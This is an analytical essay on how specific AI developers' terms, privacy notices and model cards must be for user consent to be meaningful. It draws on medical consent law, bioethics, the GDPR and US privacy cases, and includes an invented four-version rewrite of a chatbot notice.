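# How Specific AI Developers' Disclosures Must Be for Consent to Be Meaningful

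## What AI developers disclose and who is asked to agree

AI developers publish documents about what their models can do, what people may use them for and what happens to the data people type in. Individuals accept some of these documents with a click, businesses sign others, and regulators read them when deciding whether to question or stop a product. The wording they all rely on ranges from exact to almost empty. Doctors, lawyers and philosophers have considered for decades how much a person must know about something before their consent to it counts.

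A person in the United States who opens a ChatGPT account to get help with a letter from the tax office agrees to OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) by using the service, so the click on the sign-up page is close to a formality. The agreement includes the Service Terms, which add rules for particular features, and requires the user to follow the Usage Policies, a Sharing & Publication Policy and "any other documentation, guidelines, or policies we make available to you". OpenAI recommends reading its Privacy Policy, which explains in the most detail what the company does with the tax letter, but that policy is not part of the contract.

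OpenAI's index of such documents, *Terms & policies*, has 38 entries. Many have nothing to do with this user (one is the British affiliate's tax strategy), but anyone who later turns on the health feature, the wallet or the financial tools gets another notice or set of terms for each.

Someone who never opens an account is in much the same position. According to OpenAI's help article *The ChatGPT home page*, people in supported countries can type a question into the site without an account, and whether OpenAI trains its models on their chats by default depends on their location and settings. The browser stores the opt-out, so anyone who clears its data or switches devices has to check the setting again.

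### Consent, and notice and consent

Consent is permission that makes an otherwise wrongful act acceptable, such as reading a stranger's letters. That permission has limits. In an example from *The Scope of Consent*, a woman who lets one visitor into her home has not let in anybody else, and has not let that visitor kiss her. On the more formal account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, one party consents to another's doing something "under a certain description". A patient who agrees to ear surgery has not agreed to foot surgery. A chatbot user who agrees to "improving the service" has agreed to whatever that phrase covers, so specificity matters. A statement is more specific the more it narrows down what the other party will do.

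Consent can be valid without every detail, since any act has endless true descriptions. A patient who lets a nurse draw blood has validly agreed even if she doesn't know the syringe came from Scotland. Broad permission can also have limits. People who give tissue to a biobank, a store of samples for medical research, can agree to research in general without knowing which studies will follow, and they still have not permitted the sale of their data or its use by the police. On this view, the wording of the consent determines what it covers. The essay deals only with plain consent, though, and not with informed consent, the stricter medical doctrine that requires researchers and clinicians to supply specific information first.

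Online companies usually get permission through notice and consent, also called notice and choice. *Beyond Notice and Choice*, a journal article on privacy, defines this as a company publishing its terms and counting a click on "I agree", or mere use of the site, as acceptance. The privacy scholar Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, gives two reasons for the model's appeal. It seems to give people control over their information, and it suits a free market, where personal data is part of the price and an informed buyer can decide whether the price is right. US state privacy law still rests largely on this model, according to *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, an article on Nissenbaum's theory. Kang and McCosker (2026), in *Analysis of Terms of Service on Social Media Platforms*, report that social media platforms also typically obtain consent through their terms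 at account creation, without a dedicated consent form.

Medical consent requires more than most commercial deals, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes, carry no legal duty to disclose everything relevant or to check that the other side has understood. Signing up for a chatbot is a commercial deal in form, but what people type into it can be closer to what they tell a doctor. How specific the developer's documents must be depends a good deal on whether one gives more weight to the commercial comparison or the medical one.

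### The documents

A model card is a developer's summary of a model's intended uses, test results and limits. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, lists the usual contents, including foreseeable uses that the developer did not intend, performance for different groups and conditions, and descriptions of the training data. A system card covers a whole product, which may combine several models with filters and other safeguards. Leading developers now use the name for the long report on capabilities, risks and safety tests that they publish with a new model. Developers began publishing both kinds of card voluntarily, and NTIA found that the cards varied widely in depth.

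Neither kind of card is part of the user's contract. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* list the main documents that are: the Usage Policies, the Service Terms, the Sharing & Publication Policy, the Service Credit Terms and the Brand Guidelines. A clause in the American terms makes them the entire agreement between the user and OpenAI, apart from service-specific terms. System cards are also absent from the 38 entries in OpenAI's index. A person who chose ChatGPT because of a test result in a system card has no contractual promise about that result, though other law may apply.

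A usage policy lists what people may not do with a developer's product, and it binds them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for example, makes its Acceptable Use Policy part of the contract in its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025). These policies change over time. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) has 14 entries since February 2021, the latest for a version that took effect on 20 November 2026.

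Consumer terms are the contract between the developer and an individual. They set out who owns the text, how the company may use it, who bears the loss when something goes wrong and where disputes are resolved. Enterprise terms cover the same matters for business customers and usually come with a data processing agreement, which governs how the developer handles personal data on the customer's behalf. One person often accepts these terms for thousands of others. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* required anyone signing for an organisation to have legal authority to bind it.

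A privacy notice describes what personal data the company collects, why, who receives it and how long the company keeps it. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) does not apply to content that OpenAI processes for business customers, whose contracts govern that data. A bank customer who reads the public notice to learn what happens to a chat with the bank's assistant may well be reading the wrong document.

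### Who agrees, and to what

Users who accept OpenAI's terms both give permission and accept risk. They let OpenAI use their words and the model's answers to "provide, maintain, develop, and improve" its services, though they can opt out of model training. Under the American terms, OpenAI provides the service "as is", users rely on its output at their "sole risk", and OpenAI's liability is capped at $100 or twelve months' fees for the service, whichever is greater. European consumers accept less risk, because OpenAI promises them "reasonable skill and care" and the cap appears only in an addendum on business use. Neither contract includes a figure for how often the chatbot gets facts wrong.

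A deployer is an organisation that uses a developer's model in its own work or product, such as a hospital or a bank. The contract it accepts gives it duties towards other people. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), a company whose administrators can open employees' chats is responsible for obtaining "all necessary consents" from those employees. A hospital that uses ChatGPT for Healthcare must verify the product's output and must not base a decision about a patient primarily or solely on it. The usage policy also bans automating high-stakes actions in medicine, housing, employment, credit and similar areas without human review. Deployers can explain to staff and patients only what they know themselves, so when a developer's statement is vague, their explanations tend to be vague too.

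If a person signs up with a work email address, OpenAI may move their account into their employer's business account. OpenAI notifies them unless the employer has already done so. The employer, now acting as a deployer, can then have its administrator read the chats, even though the original agreement was only between the person and OpenAI.

Regulators decide whether to allow a product, ask questions about it or stop it, but they do not consent to it. *The Scope of Consent* contrasts ordinary consent with the "building consent" that a planning office grants for new homes. An ordinary person may say yes on a whim or to please a friend, but a planning official's power comes with the post, and the official has to check that the plans meet the criteria. A regulator reading a system card is in the official's position and needs enough detail to check its claims, which is more than most users need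 to make a choice.

Affected persons are people on whom someone else uses the model, such as a patient whose doctor pastes notes into a chatbot. They may never have seen any of the documents. OpenAI's privacy policy also mentions people who don't use its services but whose details are in a user's uploaded address book, and people whose publicly available information OpenAI collects to develop its models. According to *The Scope of Consent*, a person's consent releases others from duties they owe to that person, though parents can also consent for their own children. On this account, a user cannot consent for these people, such as everyone in an address book. OpenAI mostly offers people outside the agreement a remedy after the event, such as a form for requesting that it correct or remove false information about them. It considers these requests in light of the law and its technical capabilities.

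### What a statement can be specific about

*The Scope of Consent* distinguishes the act, the person who may do it and the thing it is done to. Its example of a kiss accepted now and taken twenty years later shows that timing matters too. Nissenbaum's model of privacy adds the type of information and the conditions under which it flows, and medical consent adds the risk that things go wrong. A developer's statement can specify each of these. OpenAI's privacy policy and terms contain vague and specific examples of most of them.

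| What the statement pins down | Loose | Tighter |
|---|---|---|
| The action | "improve and develop our Services" | training the models that power ChatGPT |
| The data or capability | information "publicly available on the internet" | IP address, browser type, date and time of a request |
| The purpose | "other legitimate business purposes" | finding out which of a user's phone contacts also use the service |
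| The actors | "vendors, service providers, and marketing partners" | the parent whose account a teenager has linked |
| The duration | "only as long as we need" | automatic deletion of a Temporary Chat within 30 days |
| The chance of failure | output "may not always be accurate" | an error rate on a named task, as a model card might give |

A disclosure can be specific on one point and vague on another. Exceptions can also make an exact time limit less certain. OpenAI promises to remove a chat within 30 days after the user deletes it, but it may keep the chat longer for security, safety or legal reasons, and the promise does not cover text that it has already de-identified and separated from the account.

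Kang and McCosker score the clarity of a document's words separately from its specificity, meaning how fully it describes data practices, rights and responsibilities. They are right to separate the two, because a sentence like "we use your data to make our products better" is easy to read but rules out almost no uses of the data.

### Too vague or too long

Adding detail to a vague notice makes it longer, and people do not read long text. Nissenbaum calls this problem the transparency paradox. A notice that sets out every data flow, condition and exception is unlikely to be read, let alone understood. A summary is quick to read but drops the details that would change someone's mind, such as which business partners receive the data and what they have promised to do with it. She concludes that clear text conflicts with a clear view of the practice "in all but rare instances".

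Survey evidence supports the first half of the paradox. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey that Kang and McCosker cite, 56% of American adults reported frequently clicking "agree" without reading the privacy policy, and another 22% said they sometimes did. OpenAI's US terms run to roughly 3,000 words, not counting the linked policies. Researchers at Berkeley told NTIA that long model and system cards, though important, were not serving users or affected people.

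The second half, that a summary must lose what matters, is an argument Nissenbaum based on the online advertising of 2011, when a single page view could involve a constantly changing chain of firms that even the website's owner did not understand. Some of what a chatbot user wants to know is simpler. A developer can state in one line whether staff may read the chats, or whether the chats train the next model. Both are material facts, meaning facts likely to affect a reasonable person's decision. Other facts are harder to summarize. For example, how often a model errs depends on the task, the language and how the person words the question, so any single number would mislead somebody.

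Nissenbaum also doubts that consent works in medicine because of better forms. Patients sign without grasping the details because they trust the training, licensing and professional codes behind the surgeon, whereas online the individual agreement has to "carry the entire weight of expectation". If she is right, rewriting the notice will have limited effect without some outside check on the company. NTIA more modestly suggests disclosures at several levels of depth, so that a member of the public and a research expert can each read at their own level. At present, though, the developer would still usually choose which facts go in the short version.

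## What medicine and philosophy say must be disclosed for consent to be valid

Surgeons once had much the same freedom that AI developers have now to decide which facts a person should hear before agreeing. Judges took most of it away over about forty years, in lawsuits over risks that doctors had left out. Courts first asked what other doctors would have said, then what a reasonable patient would want to know, and then what the particular patient would want to know. An American court adopted the reasonable-patient test in 1972, but Britain's highest court did not abandon the test based on other doctors until 2015.

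### Whose judgment decides what to mention

In 1974 the neurosurgeon Murray Falconer operated on a long-standing patient, Mrs Sidaway, for persistent pain in her arms. The operation left her partly paralysed. One surgeon estimated the combined risk of damage to a nerve root or the spinal cord at one to two per cent. The expert witnesses put the risk of cord damage alone, which could cause paralysis, below one per cent. Falconer died before the trial, but the judge concluded that he had probably warned her about the nerve root but had not mentioned the cord or told her that the operation was optional.

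In *Sidaway v. Bethlem Royal Hospital Governors* (1985), the House of Lords rejected Mrs Sidaway's claim. Three of the five judges relied, with some qualifications, on the Bolam test, named after a 1957 case. Under that test, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors accepts what the doctor did, even if others would have acted differently. Mrs Sidaway's own expert agreed that responsible surgeons might not mention the risk of paralysis, to avoid frightening a patient. Lord Scarman objected that this approach "leaves the determination of a legal duty to the judgment of doctors". He would have asked what a reasonable patient wanted to know, but he thought she had not proved her case on that test either, partly because nobody could by then say how her surgeon, Falconer, had assessed her.

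Scarman's alternative was already the law in Washington, D.C. Jerry Canterbury was a 19-year-old FBI clerk-typist with back pain when a neurosurgeon, William Spence, recommended a laminectomy, which removes part of a vertebra. When Canterbury's mother asked by telephone whether the operation was serious, Spence replied "not anymore than any other operation". The day after surgery, Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he could not move his legs. Nine years later he still needed crutches. At the trial, Spence put the risk of paralysis at about one per cent and said he did not think it good practice to mention it because patients might refuse surgery they needed.

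In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), the D.C. Circuit held that a doctor must disclose a risk if a reasonable person, in what the doctor knows or should know to be the patient's position, would be likely to consider it significant. It rejected medical custom as the standard because it doubted that doctors had any real custom about which risks to mention, and worried that witnesses would present a habit of silence as one. Doctors had to explain the hazards, the alternatives and the likely result of no treatment, and even a very small chance of death or serious disability might be significant. The court did not require "full" disclosure, so doctors could omit remote risks that no patient would weigh and risks that everyone knows about, such as infection. It ordered a new trial to let a jury decide whether a one per cent risk of paralysis required disclosure, and that jury found against Canterbury.

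Nadine Montgomery, who has diabetes and is just over five feet tall, was expecting her first baby in 1999. Mothers with diabetes tend to have larger babies, and 9–10% of them face shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders are too wide to pass through the pelvis. Her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, knew this but did not mention the risk because she believed that women who heard about it would ask for a caesarean, which she thought was not in their interests. During the birth the baby's shoulders got stuck, he lacked oxygen for up to 12 minutes, and he has cerebral palsy as a result.

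In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, the Scottish courts found for the health board because the chance of grave injury to the baby was small. It was about 1 in 500 for nerve damage to the arm, and less than 1 in 1,000 for a trapped cord that could cause cerebral palsy or death. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court instead considered the 9–10% chance of the baby's shoulders sticking, an emergency that can also injure the mother, and found for Montgomery. The outcome depended a good deal on which risk the courts considered. An AI developer can similarly report how often a model gets something wrong or how often an error does serious harm, and the second figure will nearly always look better.

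The judges kept the reasonable-patient test but added that a doctor must also mention a risk if she knows, or should know, that this particular patient would care about it. They took the addition from an Australian case about a patient, already blind in one eye, whose operation carried a risk of blindness in the other. They also refused to set a percentage above which a risk counts, since its importance depends on the kind of harm, the alternatives and what the patient hopes to gain. The patient does not have to ask about a risk, because the people who know least about it are the least able to ask. A doctor may stay silent if the patient prefers not to know, or if the information would seriously harm the patient's health, but not to steer the patient's choice. Doctors do not fulfil their duty by overwhelming the patient with technical detail or "routinely demanding her signature on a consent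 form".

These disclosure standards do not bind software companies. The D.C. Circuit based doctors' duty to disclose partly on how completely patients depend on them, which creates obligations that ordinary buyers and sellers do not have. A chatbot subscriber is legally closer to a buyer than to a patient. The argument for applying the medical standard to developers is strongest for facts that only they can know, such as what their own tests found or who reads the chats, because users depend on developers for those facts much as patients depend on doctors.

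If a regulator did borrow it, the choice of test would matter. Under a version of the Bolam test, a developer would only have to match its rivals, and there is hardly a common practice to match, since NTIA found that model cards vary widely in depth. The reasonable-person test suits a mass product much better. Montgomery's addition looks odd for a company that never meets most of its users, but the company sometimes knows what kinds of people they are. A developer that sells a healthcare version of its chatbot knows that doctors will use it on patients, and one that links teenagers' accounts to their parents' knows that some users are children.

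### What a person must hear and what a person must understand

Even good disclosure often fails to produce understanding. In a 2001 study of American cancer patients in clinical trials, 29% wrongly agreed that the treatment being tested had already proved to be the best for their cancer, and another 40% were unsure. Research ethicists usually hold that such patients have not consented, because a person has to understand whatever the researcher has to disclose. The philosophers Millum and Bromwich (2021) disagree in *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?*

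They ask the reader to imagine a drug with four risks, A, B, C and D. In the first case, the researcher knows only about A and B. She discloses both, adds that there may be unknown risks, and the volunteer agrees. In the second case, she also knows about C but withholds it. The volunteer understands the same things in both cases, yet his consent seems valid in the first and invalid in the second. The difference is the researcher's conduct. By withholding relevant information, she took control of his decision.

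Under one proposed rule, the person asking for consent must disclose a fact if she knows it, has reason to think it relevant to the decision, and judges that the other person would reasonably expect to hear it. A consent form would break this rule if it said that a spinal tap causes a passing headache "in rare cases", when up to a third of patients get one. Leaving out the headache would also mislead patients, even if everything on the form were true, because people assume that a doctor will mention common problems.

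Understanding is a separate and much smaller requirement. The person must understand that she is being asked for consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is permitting. She doesn't need to understand the risks or the purpose, just as someone can lend a car without knowing what the trip is for. Bromwich and Millum (2013) had already argued that consent can be valid even if the person doesn't understand everything the other party should disclose.

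This only partly helps companies whose users skim the terms. When a company counts use of its website as agreement, a person who types in a question may not realise that anyone has asked for her consent. If she doesn't, then on this account she has not consented, however good the notice was. Someone who clicks "I agree" usually knows that she is agreeing to something, but she must also know what she is agreeing to, and she may not learn that from the phrase "improving the service".

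In their 2007 book *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics*, Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill argue that consent waives particular norms, such as the ones against cutting people open or reading their letters. The person consenting needs to know which norm she is waiving and for what purpose. Complete specificity is impossible, and it is also unnecessary because the other norms stay in force. A patient who agrees to an operation, for example, has not agreed to be lied to about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they also argue that restoring trust or deterring abuse does not require disclosing every risk, as long as patients can readily get the information if they suspect something is wrong.

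Of these accounts, Manson and O'Neill's gives the most support to a short notice with the details one click away. However, the encyclopedia entry raises a difficulty for basing consent on preventing abuse. A doctor who gives an excellent explanation but finds that the patient has misunderstood a crucial risk should explain again, even though nobody suspects abuse. A more practical problem online is that access protects people only if they can use it to check, and a user who suspects that a company trained on her private chats usually has no way to do so.

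Dougherty, who replied to Millum and Bromwich in *The Grounds of the Disclosure Requirement for Informed Consent* (2021), argues in his wider work on the scope of consent that what a person has permitted depends on the evidence that bears on how to interpret her consent. If that is right, a company must go by how it could fairly interpret the user's click, given the wording and the setting, and not by a meaning of "improve" that only its lawyers have in mind. A vague phrase may therefore permit less than the company hoped, because an ordinary user who agreed to it probably had bug fixes and better answers in mind and not, say, the sale of transcripts.

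### Consent to research that nobody has planned yet

Medicine also faces the problem of uses that no one can list in advance. Researchers often ask biobank donors for broad consent, meaning agreement to a range of future studies under stated conditions. Critics object that donors cannot give informed consent to a study without knowing its purpose or risks, and would refuse some studies if asked. Defenders reply that asking every donor about every study is slow and expensive, and that some donors will have moved or died. The research also no longer puts the donor's body at risk, so the main dangers are to the donor's privacy and values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy goes further and asks why anyone should insist on consent for experiments on stored tissue when health is not at stake.

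The 2018 version of the Common Rule, the US government's regulation on research with human subjects, is a compromise. Researchers may ask for broad consent to store and reuse identifiable samples and data, but they must describe the types of research in enough detail that a reasonable person would expect the consent to cover the later studies. They must also say what they will keep and for how long, even if the answer is indefinitely, and whether they might share it and with what kinds of institution. If they do not plan to tell donors about individual studies, they must say so and add that donors might have refused some of them.

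Under the rule, when researchers use broad consent to avoid a full ethics review, an ethics board must still confirm that the new study falls within what donors agreed to. If someone refuses broad consent, the board cannot later override that refusal. These requirements do not cover samples that researchers cannot link to a person, much as OpenAI's promise to delete chats does not cover text that it has already separated from the account.

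Broad consent doesn't remove the problem of understanding. Millum and Bromwich describe a 2019 project in which Laura Beskow and Kevin Weinfurt asked a panel of experts what a person must understand to give valid consent to biobank research. After agreeing on a list, the experts learned that a third of potential participants did not understand everything on it, even after a review and a second test. For several items, more than 30% of the panel were unwilling to turn away people who had not understood them. Millum and Bromwich think this hesitation may be sound, because a donor who heard everything relevant can consent without having absorbed all of it, though one could also suspect the experts of lowering the bar to keep recruitment up.

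### Can anyone consent to a general-purpose model?

A biobank at least knows that it will be doing medical research. The developer of a general-purpose model does not know whether people will use it to write wedding speeches or to check drug doses, and Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) argue in *Can AI be Consentful?* that consent breaks down as a result. Both work at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and they are mainly concerned with the people whose data is used for training. They argue that these people can agree to the initial use of their data but cannot meaningfully agree to everything a model might later produce from it. They call this difference a "consent gap" and attribute it to three problems.

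The scope problem is that nobody can foresee the outputs. A voice actor who records audiobooks for a text-to-speech system might later hear it use her voice to endorse a politician or give financial advice. The temporality problem is that she cannot really withdraw, because removing one person's influence from a trained model is very hard. Some techniques help, such as dividing the training data into shards so that a company has to retrain only part of the model, but they become difficult at large scale and do nothing about recordings already in circulation. The last problem, the autonomy trap, is that agreeing now may narrow a person's choices later. Someone who shares her financial records may help train a lending model that later rates her a bad risk.

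Some of their evidence doesn't concern the limits of consent. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, collected billions of photographs from the web without asking anyone, so it lacked consent altogether rather than relying on vague consent. The voice actor's case is more relevant, but she doesn't need a list of every sentence the system could speak. A contract can limit the company to audiobook narration and forbid political use, and her consent then covers what the company may do with the model, even if the model can do more.

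Hugging Face's *I Clicked "I Agree", But What Am I Really Consenting To?* (2025) makes a strong point about the difficulty of withdrawing data after AI training, though it seems a familiar one to medical ethicists. Surgery is also irreversible, and patients can consent to it provided the surgeon tells them so. AI companies should therefore disclose prominently that they cannot undo training. Irreversibility remains a problem where the law promises a right to withdraw, as European data protection law does. More disclosure would hardly help with the autonomy trap, because a lending model that learns from thousands of other people's records will judge a person the same way even if she refused to share hers. The paper's remedies, such as collective bargaining and trustees with a legal duty to manage people's data in their interest, address this problem better than any notice.

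The best reply to the consent gap as a whole combines the biobank rule with Millum and Bromwich's first case. People can validly accept unknown risks if the party asking for consent hides nothing relevant that it knows and says plainly that there may be more risks. They can accept unlisted uses if that party states the types of use, the uses it rules out, and who will check. On this view, "we may use your chats to train future models, whose uses we cannot fully predict" could support valid consent if the company adds real limits and someone outside it enforces them. Without both, broad consent is close to the blank cheque its critics describe.

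This reply leaves a gap because people can disclose only what they know, and a developer that never tests whether its model repeats private text has nothing to report. Millum and Bromwich accept that a researcher whose ignorance is due to negligence does not commit what they call fraudulent disclosure, though they consider her disclosure faulty on other grounds. Medical law addresses the case more directly by holding doctors responsible for what they should have known. Adapting broad consent to AI would require a similar duty to test, since developers decide which tests to run.

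The same reasoning applies to people who rely on a model's answers. Unlike a surgeon, who knows which operation she is proposing, a chatbot's developer does not know in advance what each user will ask, so it cannot state the risk of every task. But the D.C. Circuit judged doctors by what they could foresee, not by hindsight, and developers can foresee some uses. A developer that knows people often ask about medicines or tax could state how often the model gets those questions wrong and say that it has not measured its error rate on other questions.

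### One sentence in four versions

This example and its figures are invented. A chatbot company starts with the notice "We use your content to improve our services", which tells users almost nothing they could act on. The company then rewrites the notice four times. Version 1 replaces the original sentence, and each later version adds to the one before.

| Version | Wording | Material facts it reveals |
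|---|---|---|
| 1 | "We use your chats and the files you upload to train our AI models." | "Content" includes uploaded files, and "improve" means training models |
| 2 | Adds: "Training is on unless you switch it off in Settings. We do not use your chats for advertising." | The user has a choice, the company has made it for her by default, and it rules out one use |
| 3 | Adds: "Our staff and outside contractors read some of these chats. Software removes names first but misses some. We keep the chats for three years." | Strangers may read them, anonymity is imperfect, and there is a time limit |
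| 4 | Adds: "Switching training off does not remove what a model has already learned. Testers tried 100,000 times to make our current model repeat users' private text, and it did so four times. We will ask you again before using your chats for any other purpose. An outside auditor checks this every year and publishes the result." | Training is irreversible, there is a measured chance of a leak, and there is a limit that someone else checks |

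The person from the previous section who wants help with a letter from the tax office learns from version 1 that the letter itself goes into training if she uploads it. With version 2, she can prevent that. After reading version 3, she might black out her name and income first, because a contractor could see them. Version 4 gives her a reason to change the setting before she uploads anything, since changing it afterwards may be too late.

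On Millum and Bromwich's account, the company's first sentence was defective if the company knew that contractors read chats and that users would expect to hear about it. Its brevity alone did not make it defective. Version 2 has the same defect and may mislead more people, because a notice that rules out advertising gives readers reason to think it covers anything worrying, which makes the omission of contractors harder to notice.

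Version 4 still does not list what the trained models will do, and no version could. Instead it gives a test result, a promise to ask users again and an auditor, which is roughly how the Common Rule handles studies that nobody has designed yet. The company can write it honestly only if it has run the test and hired the auditor. If it has done neither, it could still publish version 3 and add that it has not measured the risk of a leak, which some users would want to know before uploading a tax letter.

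## How courts and data protection authorities judge vague wording

The invented chatbot company's original sentence, "We use your content to improve our services", may or may not permit it to train a model on someone's tax letter, depending on where the user lives. European law sets strict conditions for consent but lets companies do a good deal without it. American courts consider how an ordinary user would have understood the words. India has passed a law on what the notice must contain.

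### Consent under European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 4(11) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, made by a statement or a clear affirmative act. Under Article 7, a company must prove that it obtained consent, keep a written request for consent separate from the rest of the document, and let people withdraw consent as easily as they gave it.

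The national data protection authorities, which enforce the GDPR, read "specific" to mean that people must be able to consent to each purpose separately. If a retailer asks customers in a single request to accept marketing emails and to let it share their details with sister companies, it has valid consent for neither. A cable network with permission to use a subscriber's viewing habits to recommend films must ask again before it lets other companies use that data for advertising. The authorities also say that purposes such as "improving users' experience" and "future research" are usually too vague unless the company adds detail.

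For consent to be "informed", a person must at least know who the company is, what each use of her data is for, what type of data it involves and that she can withdraw consent. Where relevant, the company must also tell her about automated decisions and the risks of sending data to countries with weaker protection. The company may put other details on a second page, but if its identity or purpose appears only there, it will struggle to prove that she was informed unless it can show that she opened the page.

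The GDPR requires consent to be "unambiguous", which rules out silence, pre-ticked boxes and continued use of a website. A person also cannot accept a contract and consent to the use of her data with the same click. OpenAI's American terms treat using the service as agreement, which could not count as consent under the GDPR, however clear the terms were.

Consent can be valid even when the request uses the word "improve." The authorities approve of an optional box that lets a software maker use crash reports, including ones that identify the user, to improve its program. That request names the data and covers one purpose, and the user has to tick the box herself. A chatbot company could similarly ask, next to a particular conversation, whether it may use that conversation to correct its model's mistakes.

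### Phrases that are too vague

Companies must explain what they do with personal data even when they don't need consent. The most detailed advice on wording comes from the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on transparency under Regulation 2016/679* (2017). The Working Party was the European authorities' joint advisory body until the European Data Protection Board replaced it in 2018. It gives three examples of phrases that are not clear enough:

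- "We may use your personal data to develop new services"
- "We may use your personal data for research purposes"
- "We may use your personal data to offer personalised services"

A reader cannot tell from these phrases which services or what kind of research the company means, or what the personalisation involves. The wording that lets OpenAI use people's words to "develop" its services is very close to the phrase about new services.

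In one of the acceptable examples, a shop tells customers that it will keep their shopping history and use details of past purchases to suggest other products. In another, a website records which articles a visitor has clicked on and uses that record to choose the advertisements she sees there. Both name the data and what happens as a result. They are also longer, with 33 words in the shop's sentence compared with ten in the one about personalised services. The difference is small for one purpose, but a company with thirty purposes would add a couple of pages to its notice.

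The Article 29 Working Party also advises against "may", "might", "some", "often" and "possible". A company that uses such words should be able to show why it could not avoid them and why they don't make its conduct unfair. When a use of data is complex, technical or unexpected, the company should separately spell out the most important consequences for the person. Training a language model on private chats seems to be all three. A company that plans to infer new facts about people should also tell them what kinds of fact. This would apply to a chatbot that infers from a user's questions that she is pregnant and remembers it.

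These guidelines are advice and do not bind judges, though authorities rely on them when they decide whether a notice is good enough.

### Using data without asking

Many AI developers rely on "legitimate interests" rather than consent to train on Europeans' personal data. This is one of six legal grounds for using personal data under the GDPR. The company must have a lawful interest, such as building a better product, must need the data to pursue it, and must check that people's own interests and rights do not outweigh it. The European Data Protection Board accepted in December 2024 that developers can sometimes train models on this basis, depending on the facts.

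The company must name the interest in its notice and tell people that they can object. Under the law, someone who reads the notice and does nothing has not consented. Specific wording still matters because people need it to decide whether to object. A user who reads only that the company "improves its services" has no particular reason to look for the setting that controls training.

This ground is not enough for health data and other sensitive categories, such as political opinions and religious beliefs, which require explicit consent or one of a short list of exceptions. This rule is hard for chatbot developers to apply because users type their symptoms into the same text box as ordinary requests.

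### Google, Replika and OpenAI

The French authority, the CNIL, fined Google 50 million euros in January 2019 over the process for creating a Google account while setting up an Android phone. Google had spread its explanations over several documents, and users sometimes needed five or six steps to find information such as how it used their location. The CNIL thought Google's descriptions of the data it processed, and of its purposes for doing so, were too generic and vague for people to understand how much Google could learn about them by combining data from its services.

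The CNIL also rejected Google's claim that users had consented to personalised advertising, finding the consent neither specific nor unambiguous. The setting was behind a "More options" button and was already ticked. To create an account, users also had to accept the terms of service and all the data uses described in the privacy policy together. France's highest administrative court upheld the CNIL's fine against Google in 2020.

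Italy's authority, the Garante, applied similar rules to AI companions. In 2023 it ordered Luka, the American company behind the Replika chatbot, to stop using Italians' data, and in 2025 it fined the company 5 million euros. It found that Luka had not identified a legal ground for its different uses of people's data, had an inadequate privacy policy and had no working age checks. Luka's mistake was more basic than Google's, because a company that has not worked out which legal ground applies to each use cannot write a specific notice about it.

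In its better-known case, the Garante fined OpenAI 15 million euros in November 2024. According to the Garante, OpenAI had not shown that it identified a legal ground before it began training the models behind ChatGPT, and its privacy policy fell short of the transparency rules. The decision also covered missing age checks, an earlier order to run an information campaign, and a data breach that OpenAI had not reported to the Garante.

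On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the civil court in Rome, annulled that fine and the rest of the decision, including an order that OpenAI pay for six months of public information on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet. Under the GDPR, a company with a base in one EU country deals mainly with that country's authority when its use of data crosses borders. The Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its base on 15 February 2024, about three weeks after the Garante opened formal proceedings. The Garante kept the violations that it considered finished and sent the continuing ones to Ireland. The judge held that it should have transferred everything, because competence is determined when an authority takes its final decision.

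After deciding that point, she did not consider whether the privacy policy was clear enough. The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), comments that the Garante's procedural defeat amounts in practice to a defeat on the merits. That fairly describes the practical result for the Garante, but the judgment did not approve OpenAI's notice. Google had also argued in 2019 that its case belonged in Ireland, but it lost because its Irish company did not, at the time, make the decisions about the data in question.

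The French decision is therefore the strongest European precedent on vague wording, but it concerns advertising. No court has yet used these three cases to decide how precisely a developer must describe training.

### The American test

The United States has no general federal law that requires consent for the use of personal data. Courts usually consider whether vague wording is enough for consent when users sue a company for wiretapping or invasion of privacy and the company responds that the users agreed.

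In the Gmail litigation, users alleged that Google scanned their emails to choose advertisements and build profiles of them. Google argued that they had consented through its terms, which said advertisements might be targeted to the content of information "stored on the Services". In September 2013 Judge Lucy Koh refused to dismiss the case. She found that the clause covered stored information, not emails in transit, and that users who accepted it had agreed to see advertisements, not to be profiled. Another clause let Google screen content, but Koh thought users would understand this to mean removing objectionable material. She held that consent must be actual, and that a company's disclosures must "explicitly notify" people of the practice.

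Although the users won that argument, Koh refused in 2014 to let them sue as a class. Some of them might have learned about the scanning from Google's other pages or from the news, so a court would have to ask what each user knew. A vague notice can therefore fail to prove consent and still leave users with claims too small to pursue individually.

The leading recent decision is *Calhoun v. Google, LLC* (2024), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The plaintiffs used Google's Chrome browser but chose not to "sync" it with their Google accounts. According to Chrome's privacy notice, the personal information that the browser stored "won't be sent to Google" unless the user turned on sync. The plaintiffs alleged that Chrome sent Google their browsing history, cookie identifiers and internet addresses anyway. Google did not deny collecting data from unsynced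 browsers, but pointed to its general privacy policy, which all the plaintiffs had accepted and which described collecting information from websites that use its advertising services.

The trial judge held a seven-and-a-half-hour hearing, with expert witnesses, on whether Google collected the same data from people who used other browsers. She decided that it mostly did, so the general policy applied and the users had consented. The appeals court reversed her decision because most users would never think about whether the collection differed by browser. It asked whether a reasonable user who read all the disclosures together would understand that she was agreeing to this collection. Such a user has the sophistication of the general public, not "the skill of an experienced business lawyer". The company has to prove that users consented to "the particular conduct, or substantially the same conduct",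 and it has not done so if people could plausibly read the disclosures as not revealing the practice.

The court sent back for trial the question of whether the users had consented. In June 2025 the trial judge declined to certify a class, again largely because what users knew could vary from person to person.

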